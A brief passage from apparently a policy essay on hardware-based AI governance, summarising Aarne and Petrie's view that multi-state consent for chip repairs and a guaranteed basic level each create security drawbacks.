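Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that requiring consent from several states creates a different danger. A state that secretly found a flaw in the chips could block the repair and become the only one not bound by the rules. The guaranteed basic level has a similar drawback, because the authorities could not fix a security flaw in it without the chip owners' cooperation.
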